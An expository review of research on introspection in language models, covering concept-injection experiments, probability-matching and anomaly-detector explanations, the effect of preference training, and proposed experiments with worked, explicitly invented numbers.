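Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 correctly reported the injected concept about 20% of the time at the best strength and layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. When Lindsey injected nothing, none of the standard Claude models claimed a detection in 100 trials. The true false positive rate could still be as high as about 3%, but that is too low to explain the 20%, and a false alarm would rarely name the right concept anyway. Weak injections usually went unreported, and very strong ones took over the answer, as when a strong "vegetables" vector led the model to simply write that fruits and vegetables were good for it.

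Lindsey tested several simpler explanations. One was that the vectors made Claude say yes to everything, but they did not change its answers to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. Another was that Claude claimed a detection as an excuse to talk about the concept. Lindsey changed the prompt so that Claude could talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing, and it still detected 18% of injections in 50 trials.

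Researchers also injected random vectors to test whether any disturbance would make Claude report something. Concept vectors worked at strength 2, but random vectors had to be as large as a concept vector at strength 8, and even then Claude reported something in only 9 of 100 trials. At strength 4, subtracting a concept vector worked about as well as adding one, although the words Claude then named followed no discernible pattern. Claude evidently responds to some directions much more than others, including some that match no concept anyone can name.

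The explanation in the prompt also mattered. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of affirmative answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of the 50 answers suggested that the model had recognised the concept.

### The explanation from surprise

In *Dissociating Direct Access from Inference in AI Introspection*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) describe probability matching, a way for a model to detect an injection without direct access to it. Adding a "bread" vector to a network makes it predict text about bread. But the conversation is about trials and injected thoughts, and the model's previous turn is just "Ok." The altered network would have predicted neither, so it could infer from the unexpected text that it had been altered. Lederman and Mahowald compare this to a person who concludes that he is drunk because the room is spinning.

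Invented numbers show how useful this clue could be. Suppose the network assigns a conversation a probability this low in half of the altered runs and in one of every hundred unaltered runs. The prompt gives even odds of an injection, so by Bayes' rule the probability of an injection, given such a conversation, is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.01), or 0.98. A network that inferred an injection from this clue would nearly always be right, but it would be detecting the low probability it assigned to the text, as it might with an inserted word.

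Lederman and Mahowald tested the idea on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, using 821 concepts. Detection peaked at 53.9% in Qwen and 31.7% in Llama, and neither model reported an injection when there was none. These figures exclude garbled answers, which strong injections often cause. They are also not comparable with Lindsey's 20%, because reporting an injection counted as a detection even if the model named the wrong concept.

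When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. This is partly because Qwen gives "apple" a probability of 97% when someone asks it to name a word. That can't be the whole reason, because "apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%, even though Llama gives it a probability of only 0.01% after the same request.

Two further results suggest that detecting a pattern and naming it are separate processes. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before Qwen began its answer, it claimed a detection about as often but mentioned the concept much less, especially when the injection was at middle or late layers. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the answer, while correct ones came after about 15 words when the injection was at layer 20 and about 43 when it was at layer 35. The model seems to find the right word only after continued steering toward it.

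### Asking about another model

If the altered network is only detecting that the prompt is odd, it should be as likely to report tampering in another model as in itself. In the third-person version of the test, Lederman and Mahowald showed the altered model a transcript of the usual conversation, told it that the researcher was talking to a different AI, and asked whether that AI had an injected thought. The other model did not exist, and its only response in the transcript was "Ok."

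Unaltered models never reported an injection, but altered ones often did. When the injection was at a late layer, Qwen sometimes reported one more often in the other model than in itself. When it was at an early layer, Qwen mostly reported one in itself, with a gap of up to 51 percentage points. Lederman and Mahowald took the late-layer results as evidence of probability matching and the early-layer gap as evidence that the model also had direct access to its own states.

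Psychologists have made a similar comparison with people. The essay *LLM Introspection Research Is Missing Nisbett and Wilson's* describes a study in which Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked participants which word lists had influenced their answers, and asked outside observers to guess. The observers' guesses matched the participants' beliefs but were unrelated to the actual influences. The participants had apparently relied on the same general theories as the observers.

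Another experiment tested probability matching more directly by changing the model's first reply from "Ok." to the name of the concept, such as "Blood." This reply should be improbable to an unaltered network. Injecting a "blood" vector should make it less improbable, so the network should be less likely to report an injection. This happened in the third-person version, where unaltered models reported that the model in the transcript had an injected thought, and injecting the matching vector could make these reports less frequent. In the first-person version, the reply helped altered models name the concept but did not reduce detection.

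In the first-person control, unaltered Qwen and Llama had an inexplicable "Blood." in their own turn. The prompt had told them that half of the trials involved an injection, but they never claimed to detect one. When the same word appeared in another model's turn, they treated it as evidence of tampering.

### Why the case for direct access weakened

Lederman and Mahowald later came to doubt their argument from the gap at early layers. The third-person prompt was much longer than the first-person one because it quoted the whole conversation. They therefore wrote equally long prompts that described the transcript as the model's own conversation. With these prompts, detection at early layers fell to about the third-person level. They also wrote a short third-person prompt that asked Qwen about a second participant called "Chat".

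| Prompt | Whose injection the question is about | Length | Claims of injection at early layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live conversation | The model's own | Short | High |
| Quoted transcript | Another model's | Long | Low |
| Quoted transcript | The model's own | Long | Low |
| Live conversation with "Chat" | Another participant's | Short | Much higher than with the long prompts, but often below the model's own |

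Most of the original gap therefore came from prompt length. The difference between the two short prompts still favours direct access, but the second one gave "Chat" a role that Qwen had not encountered in training. Lederman and Mahowald consider the results too sensitive to wording to support their earlier conclusion.

An injection may also produce the third-person claims by making the model more willing to affirm strange statements in this kind of prompt, rather than through surprise. In other tests, Lederman and Mahowald kept the announcement that half of the trials would be real but asked about things that could not be true. With an injection, Qwen claimed up to 29% of the time that it had hands and could feel them. Asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind, it said yes up to 16.3% of the time with an injection, but always said no without one.

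Ordinary factual questions had given little sign of this bias. In most cases, the altered models wrongly said yes less than 3% of the time, though Qwen said yes 22.7% of the time when asked whether it had a special interest in fruits, perhaps because of its preference for apples. But factual questions are a weak control because the effect of a push towards "yes" depends heavily on the starting probability, as explained in a discussion of *Introspection or Entropy*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A push that multiplies the odds of "yes" by 20 raises a probability of 0.01% to only 0.2%, but raises one of 30% to 90%. If a model is certain that penguins don't live at the North Pole, its probability of saying they do will hardly change, even if the injection pushes every answer towards "yes" equally.

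Lederman and Mahowald partly answer this using the logit lens, a method that applies the network's final output step to an earlier layer to see which tokens that layer favours. On the detection question, injection greatly raised the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers, even in trials where the model went on to answer "no". On the factual questions, it mostly lowered the ratio. Comparing ratios avoids the problem of unequal starting points, so a uniform push towards "yes" can't explain both results. The results don't rule out a push that affects only strange questions about minds and experiments.

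### A default "no" and what switches it off

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), including Lindsey, looked inside the network for the cause of the reports. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers, and injected 500 concepts at layer 37. To trace the effect, they divided the computation in each later layer into features, each of which responds to a particular kind of input. They found a two-stage process.

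1. Just after the injection, a very large number of features become more active as the injection gets stronger. Macar and colleagues call them evidence carriers. Some are related to the concept, such as features for geological terms when the concept is granite, while others respond to things like emphatic interjections.
2. The evidence carriers suppress a smaller set of "gate" features in layers 45 to 61. These gates favour the answer "No" and are most active when there is no injection. Once the carriers have suppressed them, the model can answer "Yes".

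The researchers tested each stage by changing the features directly. When they restored the gates to their normal activity during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they set the gates to their suppressed values in a run without an injection, the model claimed to detect one up to 25.1% of the time. Removing the evidence carriers roughly doubled the activity of the most important gate. No small group of carriers had much effect by itself, so the gates seem to add up many weak signals.

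Adding a vector and subtracting it both reduce the gates' activity, so the gates respond to departures from normal in either direction. This counts against the idea that detection occurs merely because some concept vectors point towards "yes". If one such direction explained every detection, reversing a vector that triggered detection should prevent it. Macar and colleagues took pairs of concepts that Gemma detected well and injected the difference between them in both directions. In 23.3% of the pairs, both directions triggered detection.

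The circuit also gives some reason to doubt that Gemma relies on probability matching, although the study did not test this. To use its surprise at the prompt, the network would need attention to carry information from earlier words to the position where it answers. But disabling attention in any one layer after the injection hardly affected detection. The vector was present at the answering position, so the evidence carriers there could respond to it directly. Several attention layers might still carry the same information, in which case disabling one would make little difference.

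### What preference training adds

The base version of Gemma reported an injection in 42.3% of trials without one and about 40% of trials with one, so its answers gave no information about whether an injection had occurred. After post-training, the assistant version detected 39% of injections at the same strength, with no false positives. Post-training therefore did more than make the model reluctant to say yes. Greater reluctance alone would have lowered both rates without creating a difference between them.

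The public training stages of OLMo 3.1 32B helped to locate the change. Supervised fine-tuning left a high false positive rate and no ability to tell the trials apart. The ability first appeared after direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. Macar and colleagues then ran their own short training sessions, all but one of them starting from the fine-tuned model:

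| Training | Claims with an injection minus claims without one (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Preference pairs | +14.4 |
| Preference pairs, starting from the base model | +8.4 |
| Shuffled preference pairs | +0.6 |
| The better answers only, as examples | −13.5 |
| Preference pairs with the preferences reversed | −21.8 |

A negative figure means that the model claimed an injection more often when there was none than when there was one, possibly because the vector garbled some answers that would otherwise have been false claims. The ability appears to come from the contrast between better and worse answers, since the better answers alone did not help. The subject of the training data mattered much less. Each type of data produced some ability on its own, and removing any one type did not eliminate it.

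However, the base model that Rubin and colleagues tested could usually identify the sentence whose activations they had altered, although their perturbations were large. Preference training may therefore contribute more by reliably connecting a signal to a yes-or-no answer than by creating the signal. In Gemma's base model, the gates responded much more weakly to injections, which fits this account.

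Post-training can also hide the ability, because it teaches assistants to refuse some requests and teaches many to deny having thoughts. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations that produces refusals, detection of weaker injections rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. They also trained a single vector, present throughout, to improve the model's reports. It raised detection of new concepts by about 75 percentage points without adding false positives. They conclude that the vector mainly makes the model more likely to report what it already detects, rather than creating a new ability, because it also helped when they injected concepts at layers after the one where they had added it.

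### Signals that remain after the injection

In Lindsey's experiment, the vector was still affecting the network while it answered. *Latent Introspection* avoided this complication by removing the vector before Qwen2.5-Coder-32B answered, so the model had to answer from its stored states. Injection raised the probability of "yes" to 39.9% when the prompt included a document explaining how a transformer can use its earlier states. Without that document, injection raised the probability only from 0.2% to 0.3%.

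The information was present either way. The logit lens showed the signal appearing around layer 48 of 64, peaking at about layer 60 and dropping sharply in the last two or three layers, so a sampled answer would usually be "no" even though "yes" was favoured in layers just below the output. This resembles the default "no" that Macar and colleagues found, but nobody has shown that the same mechanism produces both.

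Wording had a large effect that was hard to explain. Accuracy (the average of the rates for injected and uninjected trials) reached 84% when the model was asked whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" and was also given a page of meaningless filler text. That question is easier, because a model could answer it from the concept's lingering effect without detecting the interference. In Llama 3.3 70B, the explanatory document lowered accuracy instead of raising it, from 75.2% to 37.9%, which is worse than guessing.

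The factual control questions don't exclude a general push towards "yes", a weakness described in *Introspection or Entropy*. A rise in the probability of "yes" from 0.8% to 39.9% multiplies its odds by about 82. The same multiplication would add less than 0.2 percentage points on a factual question where "yes" starts at 0.002%, which is within the study's range for a negligible change. The probability shifted by as much as 25.8 points on questions where the model was less sure of the correct "no", such as whether snakes have eyelids.

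In a separate test, the model had to choose the injected concept from a numbered list of nine, reordered each time, instead of answering yes or no. With the best of 24 prompts, its layers near the output identified "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89% of the time, but never identified "cats" or "bread". A general push towards "yes" can't produce this result. Lederman and Mahowald object that it shows only that the effects of an injection persist, not that the model recognises them, and *Latent Introspection* accepts this. With the same prompt, the model was no better than chance at saying whether there had been an injection.

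Removing the vector before the question doesn't rule out probability matching either. The vector was active while the network read the first message, so that message may have been surprising, and the stored states could have kept a record of the surprise.

### Locating the altered token

A commenter on *Skepticism about introspection in LLMs* proposed injecting a concept into one of several sentences and asking the model which one, as another way to avoid the bias towards "yes". *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, published in September 2026, used a similar task with single tokens. The prompt listed ten labelled tokens, and the researchers altered the activations at one of them or at none. The model had to give the label of the altered token or answer "none", and only its first output token counted.

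Three small models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, named the right token in 44% to 66% of the injected trials, compared with 10% for random guessing among the ten. The researchers had selected the 300 concepts that worked best in earlier trials, so the score for an average concept would be lower. With some labels, the models also reported many injections that hadn't happened. When the labels were digits in shuffled order, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered "none" in only 13% of untouched trials. Its success at locating injections therefore doesn't mean it can reliably tell whether one took place.

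The model's reports depended in large part on two groups of attention heads. In the middle layers, 32 "gate heads" affected whether the model reported a position, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer affected which position it reported. When the researchers combined gate-head outputs from an injection at one token with router-head outputs from an injection at another, the model named the router heads' token about 38% of the time and the gate heads' token 3% to 5% of the time.

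Macar and colleagues had found no single attention head that mattered in Gemma 3 27B, possibly because their task was different. In their experiment, the vector was present where the model answered, but here attention had to carry the information from one earlier token to the answer.

The router heads attended mainly to the token immediately after the altered one. The study does not connect this with surprise, but probability matching would predict it, because altering the state at one token changes the network's prediction of the next, so the mismatch would first appear there. A more ordinary explanation is that attention heads often copy information about a token to its successor. The random-vector control is also evidence against surprise as the whole explanation. Random vectors of the same size should disturb the network's predictions to some extent too, but the models located them less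 than 10% of the time.

### Whether an anomaly detector is more than pattern matching

Lindsey suggested that a mechanism for detecting anomalies could explain his results. It would compare the network's activations with what is normal for the current prompt, which is harder than comparing them with a fixed standard because what is normal varies between prompts. The gates in Gemma behave much like such a mechanism. Researchers disagree about how significant it would be.

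Those who are impressed can point out that the text is identical in trials with and without an injection. If Claude reported an injected thought only because people write such things after such questions, it should have done so equally often in both kinds of trial, but it did so only when Lindsey had altered its activations. This is good evidence that such reports are more than imitations of what people say. Models also don't encounter concept injection in ordinary training, so they can't have memorised the correct response to it. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* argues that anomaly detection can count as introspection, because a report based on it can meet Lindsey's definition.

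Singh and colleagues accept that an injection test requires access to internal states, but they dispute what the reports are about. In Lindsey's experiment, "my activations were altered" and "my state is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials. To separate them, Singh and colleagues added trials in which they told the model in the text that it was obsessed with a certain concept, without altering anything inside the network. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had detected real injections with few false positives, often reported injections in these trials too.

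That mistake is understandable when only two answers are available, since the prompt had in a sense put a thought into the model. Singh and colleagues therefore added a third answer, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama still performed near chance and mostly chose "injection", while Qwen mostly chose "no intervention". *Latent Introspection* similarly found that Qwen did about as well when the prompt falsely said that researchers had changed the model's weights as when it correctly described the injection. Models evidently detect that something is unusual without identifying its cause.

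That is weaker than Lindsey's wording may suggest, but the detection is no less internal. A person who feels feverish can be right that something is wrong without knowing whether the cause is an infection or a vaccine. Singh and colleagues themselves distinguish knowing the source of a disturbance from representing one's own states, and a system could do either without the other. Their deeper objection is that a simple threshold on activations would give the same reports, and the circuit in Gemma is little evidence against it. In that circuit, many weak signals add up until they switch off a default "No", and nothing in the process needs to represent the network or its thoughts.

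Even in people, accurate answers about their own minds may not be enough to establish introspection. *Skepticism about introspection in LLMs* describes a hypothetical case of "introspective blindsight", in which someone reliably guesses the answers to questions about his own mind without experiencing anything he could report on. According to the essay, it is unclear whether this would be introspection.

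On the evidence so far, the detector matches patterns in the network's own activations, so it does more than match patterns in the text. The evidence that it represents those activations as its own is much weaker. When Macar and colleagues reversed the roles in the conversation, so that the user rather than the assistant had to detect the injection, Gemma still detected some injections and made no false claims. A mechanism that specifically monitored the assistant's thoughts should have depended more on who was speaking.

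The results also don't directly apply to unexpected words. A concept vector disturbs the network far more than one odd word is likely to, and unaltered models reported nothing after the replies of "Blood." But some evidence carriers respond to emphatic interjections, which people use when something surprises them, so a network might have learned to track surprise in ordinary text and then use some of the same features when an experimenter disturbs it. That would help explain how models can detect a kind of interference that they never met in training, but the idea needs evidence that an unexpected word suppresses the same gates.

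## Tests proposed to separate the explanations

An injection can show that a model's verdict depends on its internal states, but the injection may itself create that dependence. kindgracekind therefore proposed three tests that don't alter the network. Two add or remove a prefix, and the third has two models look for insertions in each other's text. None of these tests can isolate the stored-expectation route, because a model computes new expectations whenever it reads a text. A test that isolates it must control what the network stores as well as what it reads.

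### Adding or removing a prefix

In the first prefix test, the model generates text after some extra characters, such as a row of spaces. It then looks for insertions in the text, once with the spaces in place and once without them. In the second, the model generates the text normally and the experimenter adds the spaces afterwards. kindgracekind reasons that every generated token follows from the model's own predictions, so expectations and results become closely linked over a long text. Adding or removing the spaces shifts all the tokens, which might break that link without changing the words. If detection then got worse, the model had probably been using its stored expectations, because a model that judged only the words should do equally well either way.

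However, the shift doesn't separate the words from the expectations. When the model reads the text without the spaces, it processes "You're absolutely" again, predicts "right" again and stores new keys and values. If "wrong" comes next, it still doesn't match the prediction. Many current models, including Llama, also encode only the distance between tokens, so moving them all by the same amount hardly affects the attention between them. Either route should therefore produce almost no change.

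A meaningful prefix would change the results but still wouldn't separate the routes. Suppose the model writes "You're absolutely wrong" under an instruction to contradict the user, and the experimenter then deletes the instruction. When the model rereads the text, "wrong" is odd in the text and also conflicts with the model's new prediction.

The test would be more useful if the software deleted the instruction but kept the states the network had stored for the later tokens. The visible words would then favour "right", while the stored prediction favoured "wrong". But the states for the user's message would also contain information from the instruction, so the model might accept "wrong" because the instruction had changed how it interpreted the message.

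### Two models reading each other's text

In the exchange test, model A generates text and model B looks for insertions in it, then the models switch roles. The stored-expectation route predicts that each model will do better on its own text, where its predictions are more confident and an inserted word stands out more. The text-only route predicts no difference, although kindgracekind acknowledges that a model's greater familiarity with its own style could produce the same advantage.

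Equal performance wouldn't settle the question either, because model B forms its own expectations as it reads A's text. If those expectations resemble A's, B can find the inserted word by comparing it with the expectations B had stored.

A comparison from Song and colleagues' temperature study would improve the exchange. They asked other models to judge a sentence, and also gave the prompt and sentence back to the model that wrote it, as material to analyse. The model has the same weights and the same familiarity with the style in both settings, so style can't explain an advantage that appears only in the original conversation. The two prompts would need to be equally long, because Lederman and Mahowald traced most of a similar gap to prompt length.

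### Changed reasoning and replaced words

In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran a version of the exchange on chains of thought, the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. They tested four open models on science, mathematics and general-knowledge questions. They altered half of the chains, for instance by deleting the second half or inserting a sentence about the Amazon rainforest, and asked the models whether anyone had modified the reasoning. The models did only modestly better than chance, and no better than chance when they weren't warned that someone might have tampered with it.

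An earlier informal study by Cywiński and colleagues (2025) produced similar evidence. According to Napa and colleagues, it found that DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B rarely flagged edits to their reasoning on maths problems, but were more likely to notice edits that contradicted instructions or affected a decision.

To test for self-awareness, Napa and colleagues compared how accurately models detected changes to their own reasoning and to another model's. On the general-knowledge questions, no model showed a significant difference. They conclude that the models use a general ability to spot abnormal reasoning and have no special knowledge of their own reasoning. The evidence does not establish this, because with 200 questions per condition, the margin of error on a difference between two accuracies is about 10 percentage points, so the study could have missed a small advantage. The prompt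 also told the model when the reasoning came from another model, so the actual source and the stated source changed together. Testing each actual source with each stated source would separate their effects.

The type of change also limits what the comparison can show. The Amazon sentence is obviously out of place. When Napa and colleagues told the models that a step had been inserted and asked where, the models found it between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time on the general-knowledge questions. They located deleted or paraphrased steps less than 10% of the time. When the inserted step was relevant to the problem but didn't follow from the previous one, accuracy at detecting a change fell below 50%. A model that always answered "no" would have scored about 50%, so something other than failing to notice changes must have lowered the score, perhaps answers without a readable verdict.

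All the successful detections printed in the paper rest on visible clues. For example, Kimi K2.5 noticed that a chain assessed options G and I but skipped H. A test of stored expectations would need changes that look natural to other readers but differ from what the model was going to write.

A model can also recover from a change without reporting it. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) interrupts a model's reasoning at fixed points with paraphrases, random characters, invented facts and other material, then lets the model continue. The test measures whether the model still reaches the right answer, which doesn't require recognising the interference.

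Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, measured models' internal reactions separately from their written ones. His software replaced every "the" with an odd word, such as "scarf" or "canoe", as a model wrote its answer. He ran 10,100 trials on each of 19 open models. In all 19, average surprisal over the eight tokens after a replacement was 0.06 to 0.54 nats higher than in an untouched answer. The share of replies that commented on the odd word ranged from 1% to 46%, and fewer than 0.1% of all replies stated that a word had been substituted.

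The rise in surprisal doesn't show that the models compared "scarf" with an expectation. Repeated replacements make a text less coherent, so any reader would find the rest harder to predict. The panel of models that classified the replies was also given only altered replies, so the study provides no false positive rate.

In this design, the experimenter knows which word the model originally produced, but Cetoli doesn't use this advantage. In one reply, the software replaced "the" with "rowboat", and the model wrongly explained that it had meant to say "That's all!" Researchers could ask for the original word every time, but "the" is easy to guess from grammar. A better test would replace words that the model strongly expects but other capable readers wouldn't guess.

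### Odd words of equal surprisal

If a model's reports depend only on the size of a surprise signal, two words with the same surprisal should trigger them equally often, whatever makes each word odd. The local-global test in brain research suggests how to choose the words. If a user asks for a recipe without butter and the answer reaches "Now melt the", the word "butter" fits the phrase but breaks the user's rule, while "ladder" breaks no rule but makes no sense. An experimenter could look for contexts like this where the model gives both words a probability of about 0.001. The entropy of the model's prediction is also the same for both words, because they follow the same context. Each word should also be used as the other kind of oddity in another conversation, so that a difference in reports can't come from the words themselves.

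Without this matching, the size of the surprise would vary with the kind of violation. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) found that, in every model tested, surprise was higher on average for violations of meaning than for violations of syntax. The two ranges overlapped considerably, so it should be possible to find matched pairs.

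If a model reported some words more often than others with equal surprisal, that would count against a simple threshold on surprisal. However, *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) cites evidence that errors of grammar and word form register in earlier layers than errors of meaning, and that violations of common sense often produce no significant surprisal in any intermediate layer. Two words with equal surprisal at the output can therefore produce different signals inside the network, so the experimenter would have to match those signals as well as the output surprisal.

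This design tests only the surprise signal. A reader of the text can identify both "butter" and "ladder" as odd, and so can a model that compares them with the ingredient it had predicted.

### Words the model drew itself

Experimenters could also compare inserted words with equally improbable words that the model drew by chance. Since the network is in the same state in both cases, no internal detector can tell them apart. A short derivation, which doesn't come from the literature, gives the limit for any mixture of words. If p is the model's probability for each word, q is the inserter's, and half of the trials are insertions, the best possible accuracy is

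A = ½ + ¼ Σ |p − q|,

summed over the vocabulary. This assumes a detector that knows both sets of probabilities.

In the "You're absolutely" example, the highest possible detection accuracy is 99.95% if the inserter always writes "wrong" (probability 0.001) and 95.05% if the inserter always writes "correct" (0.099). If the inserter draws words with the model's own probabilities, the maximum is 50%. An inserted word drawn this way can therefore be undetectable even where the model strongly expects a particular word.

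The comparison is still useful as a check on the experiment. Collecting 400 natural cases of a word with probability 0.001 would take about 400,000 draws, though each draw requires only one token. If a model then distinguished these cases from matched insertions, it must have relied on something other than the words. The software might have split the inserted word into different tokens or left hidden tags around it, as the testing software in Wang and colleagues' study did.

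### An outside reader with the probabilities

Comparing the tested model with an outside reader is a stronger test if the reader receives information in steps. The reader could start with the text alone, then receive the surprisal and entropy at each position, and finally the words to which the model had given high probability. If the reader matches the model from the text alone, the model's verdicts are not evidence that it used private information. If the reader matches it only after receiving the surprisals, the model was probably using the word's improbability. If the reader also needs the list of likely words, the model was probably using its predictions of specific words. If the model still did better after all three steps, that would suggest it had used something its output probabilities don't contain. Aoki and colleagues allow outside observers only the text, so by their standard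 even the surprisals would count as inside information.

Singh and colleagues showed why such a comparison is necessary, using tasks in which models predicted labels calculated from their own activations. In one task, the labels described how strongly a model favoured a fact it had learned over a contradictory claim in the prompt. Llama 3 70B predicted labels about the learned fact with an accuracy of 0.46 and Gemma 3 27B with 0.48. Simple classifiers that received only the input embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", scored 0.50 and 0.57. A label calculated from hidden states can therefore still be easy to infer from the input.

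Surprisal has the same weakness, because capable models mostly expect the same words. Test items would be most informative where the outside reader and the tested model expect different words. The best outside readers would be models nearly identical to the tested one, although they would disagree with it on few items.

### Removing the surprise signal

To test whether a report depends on a surprise signal, researchers could remove the signal while keeping the model's reading of the text intact. One method uses the curve that Asvin G. and Lindsey found in the activations:

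h′ = h − P(h − m)

Here m is the average of the activations h, and P keeps only the part along the directions of the surprisal curve. The formula sets that part to its average value and leaves the rest unchanged. If the model then stopped reporting odd words but could still repeat the text and answer questions about it, that would show that its reports depend on those directions. Removing the same number of random directions would show how much of the effect came from general damage.

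The directions differ on other text, so the experimenter would have to take them from the model's own answers. The removal would also have to cover later tokens. Asvin G. and Lindsey found an ordered curve for the surprisal of both the current and the previous token, so the record persists for at least one step. Their haggis experiment came closest to this test, but it split up the change caused by the swap and did not remove the signal from an ordinary run.

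Atkinson and colleagues used a method that doesn't require knowing what the signal looks like. They scored how much each part of the weights they had added to a model contributed to its choices and to its descriptions of those choices, then compared the two sets of scores. The average similarity was 0.34 in 32 models that described themselves accurately and 0.08 in 32 that did not. Researchers could similarly compare the parts of a network that raise entropy after an odd word with those that produce the answer "not me". A high similarity would suggest a shared cause but wouldn't prove one, because both tasks involve processing the same word.

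### A worked example

The following design and all its numbers are invented. It removes the model's reaction to a word by substituting states from a conversation in which the same word was expected, without identifying any directions.

A user writes that a train leaves at nine and asks the model to confirm the time. The answer begins "The train leaves at", and the model gives "nine" a high probability, but the experimenter inserts "ten" instead. In a partner conversation, the user writes that the train leaves at ten, so the same answer is expected. The two conversations have the same number of tokens, so the experimenter can copy stored states from one to the other. The experimenter does this after the network has read the whole answer and just before the user asks, "Did you mean to write that time?"

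On the rereading account, the model compares "ten" with the user's message. On the surprise-record account, it uses a trace the network left at "ten" or just after. On the stored-expectation account, it compares "ten" with the prediction stored at "The train leaves at". The model uses earlier states in both of the last two accounts, but the relevant information is at different tokens.

The experimenter prepares 400 different pairs of conversations and runs each pair in six conditions, which makes 2,400 trials. Repeating the same conversation would add nothing, because the network would compute the same probabilities every time. The table shows how often the model should disown the time in its answer:

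| Time in the answer | States copied from another conversation | Rereading | Surprise record | Stored expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nine | None | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| ten | None | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| ten | Whole answer, from a conversation where "ten" was also unexpected | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| ten | "ten" and everything after it, from the partner | 60% | 5% | 60% |
| ten | "The train leaves at", from the partner | 60% | 60% | 5% |
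| nine | "The train leaves at", from the partner | 5% | 5% | 60% |

The third condition measures the disturbance that copying alone causes. Its source could be a conversation that differs only in the platform number. With 400 trials per condition, the margin of error on a difference between two rates is at most about 7 percentage points, far less than the predicted differences of 55 points.

After each kind of copying, the experimenter also asks the model, in a separate run, what time the user gave. If the model answers "ten" when the user wrote "nine", the copied states have changed how it reads the message, and the experimenter must exclude that pair. The experimenter should report how many pairs were excluded, because excluding many could bias the result.

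- **Rereading alone** would be refuted if copying either part of the answer from the partner changed the rate by more than 20 points, compared with the matching control, while the model still gave the user's time correctly.
- **The surprise record** would be refuted as the main cause if copying "ten" and everything after it left the rate within 10 points of the third condition.
- **The stored expectation** would be refuted as the main cause if copying "The train leaves at" left both rates within 10 points of their controls.

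Smaller drops in both conditions would suggest that the model combines several sources. If the model disowned "nine" as often as "ten" before any copying, the experiment could not test any of the explanations.

Even clear evidence that the model stores expectations wouldn't show that it represents them as its own. To test for that, the experimenter could present the same lines as a conversation between two other people, in a prompt of equal length, much like the forum exchange suggested for "bread".

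### Predictions of the three explanations

| Test | Rereading | Surprise record | Stored expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add or remove a row of spaces | Almost no change | Almost no change | Almost no change |
| Exchange between two models | Equal, or better on own text if the style is familiar | Better on own text | Better on own text |
| Two kinds of odd word with equal surprisal | Rates may differ | Equal rates, if the internal signals also match | Rates may differ |
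| Rare words drawn by the model or inserted | Equal rates | Equal rates | Equal rates |
| Outside reader | Matches the model from the text alone | Needs the surprisals | Needs the list of likely words |
| Remove the surprise signal | No change | Fewer reports | No change |
| Copy states that expected the odd word | No change | No change | Fewer reports |
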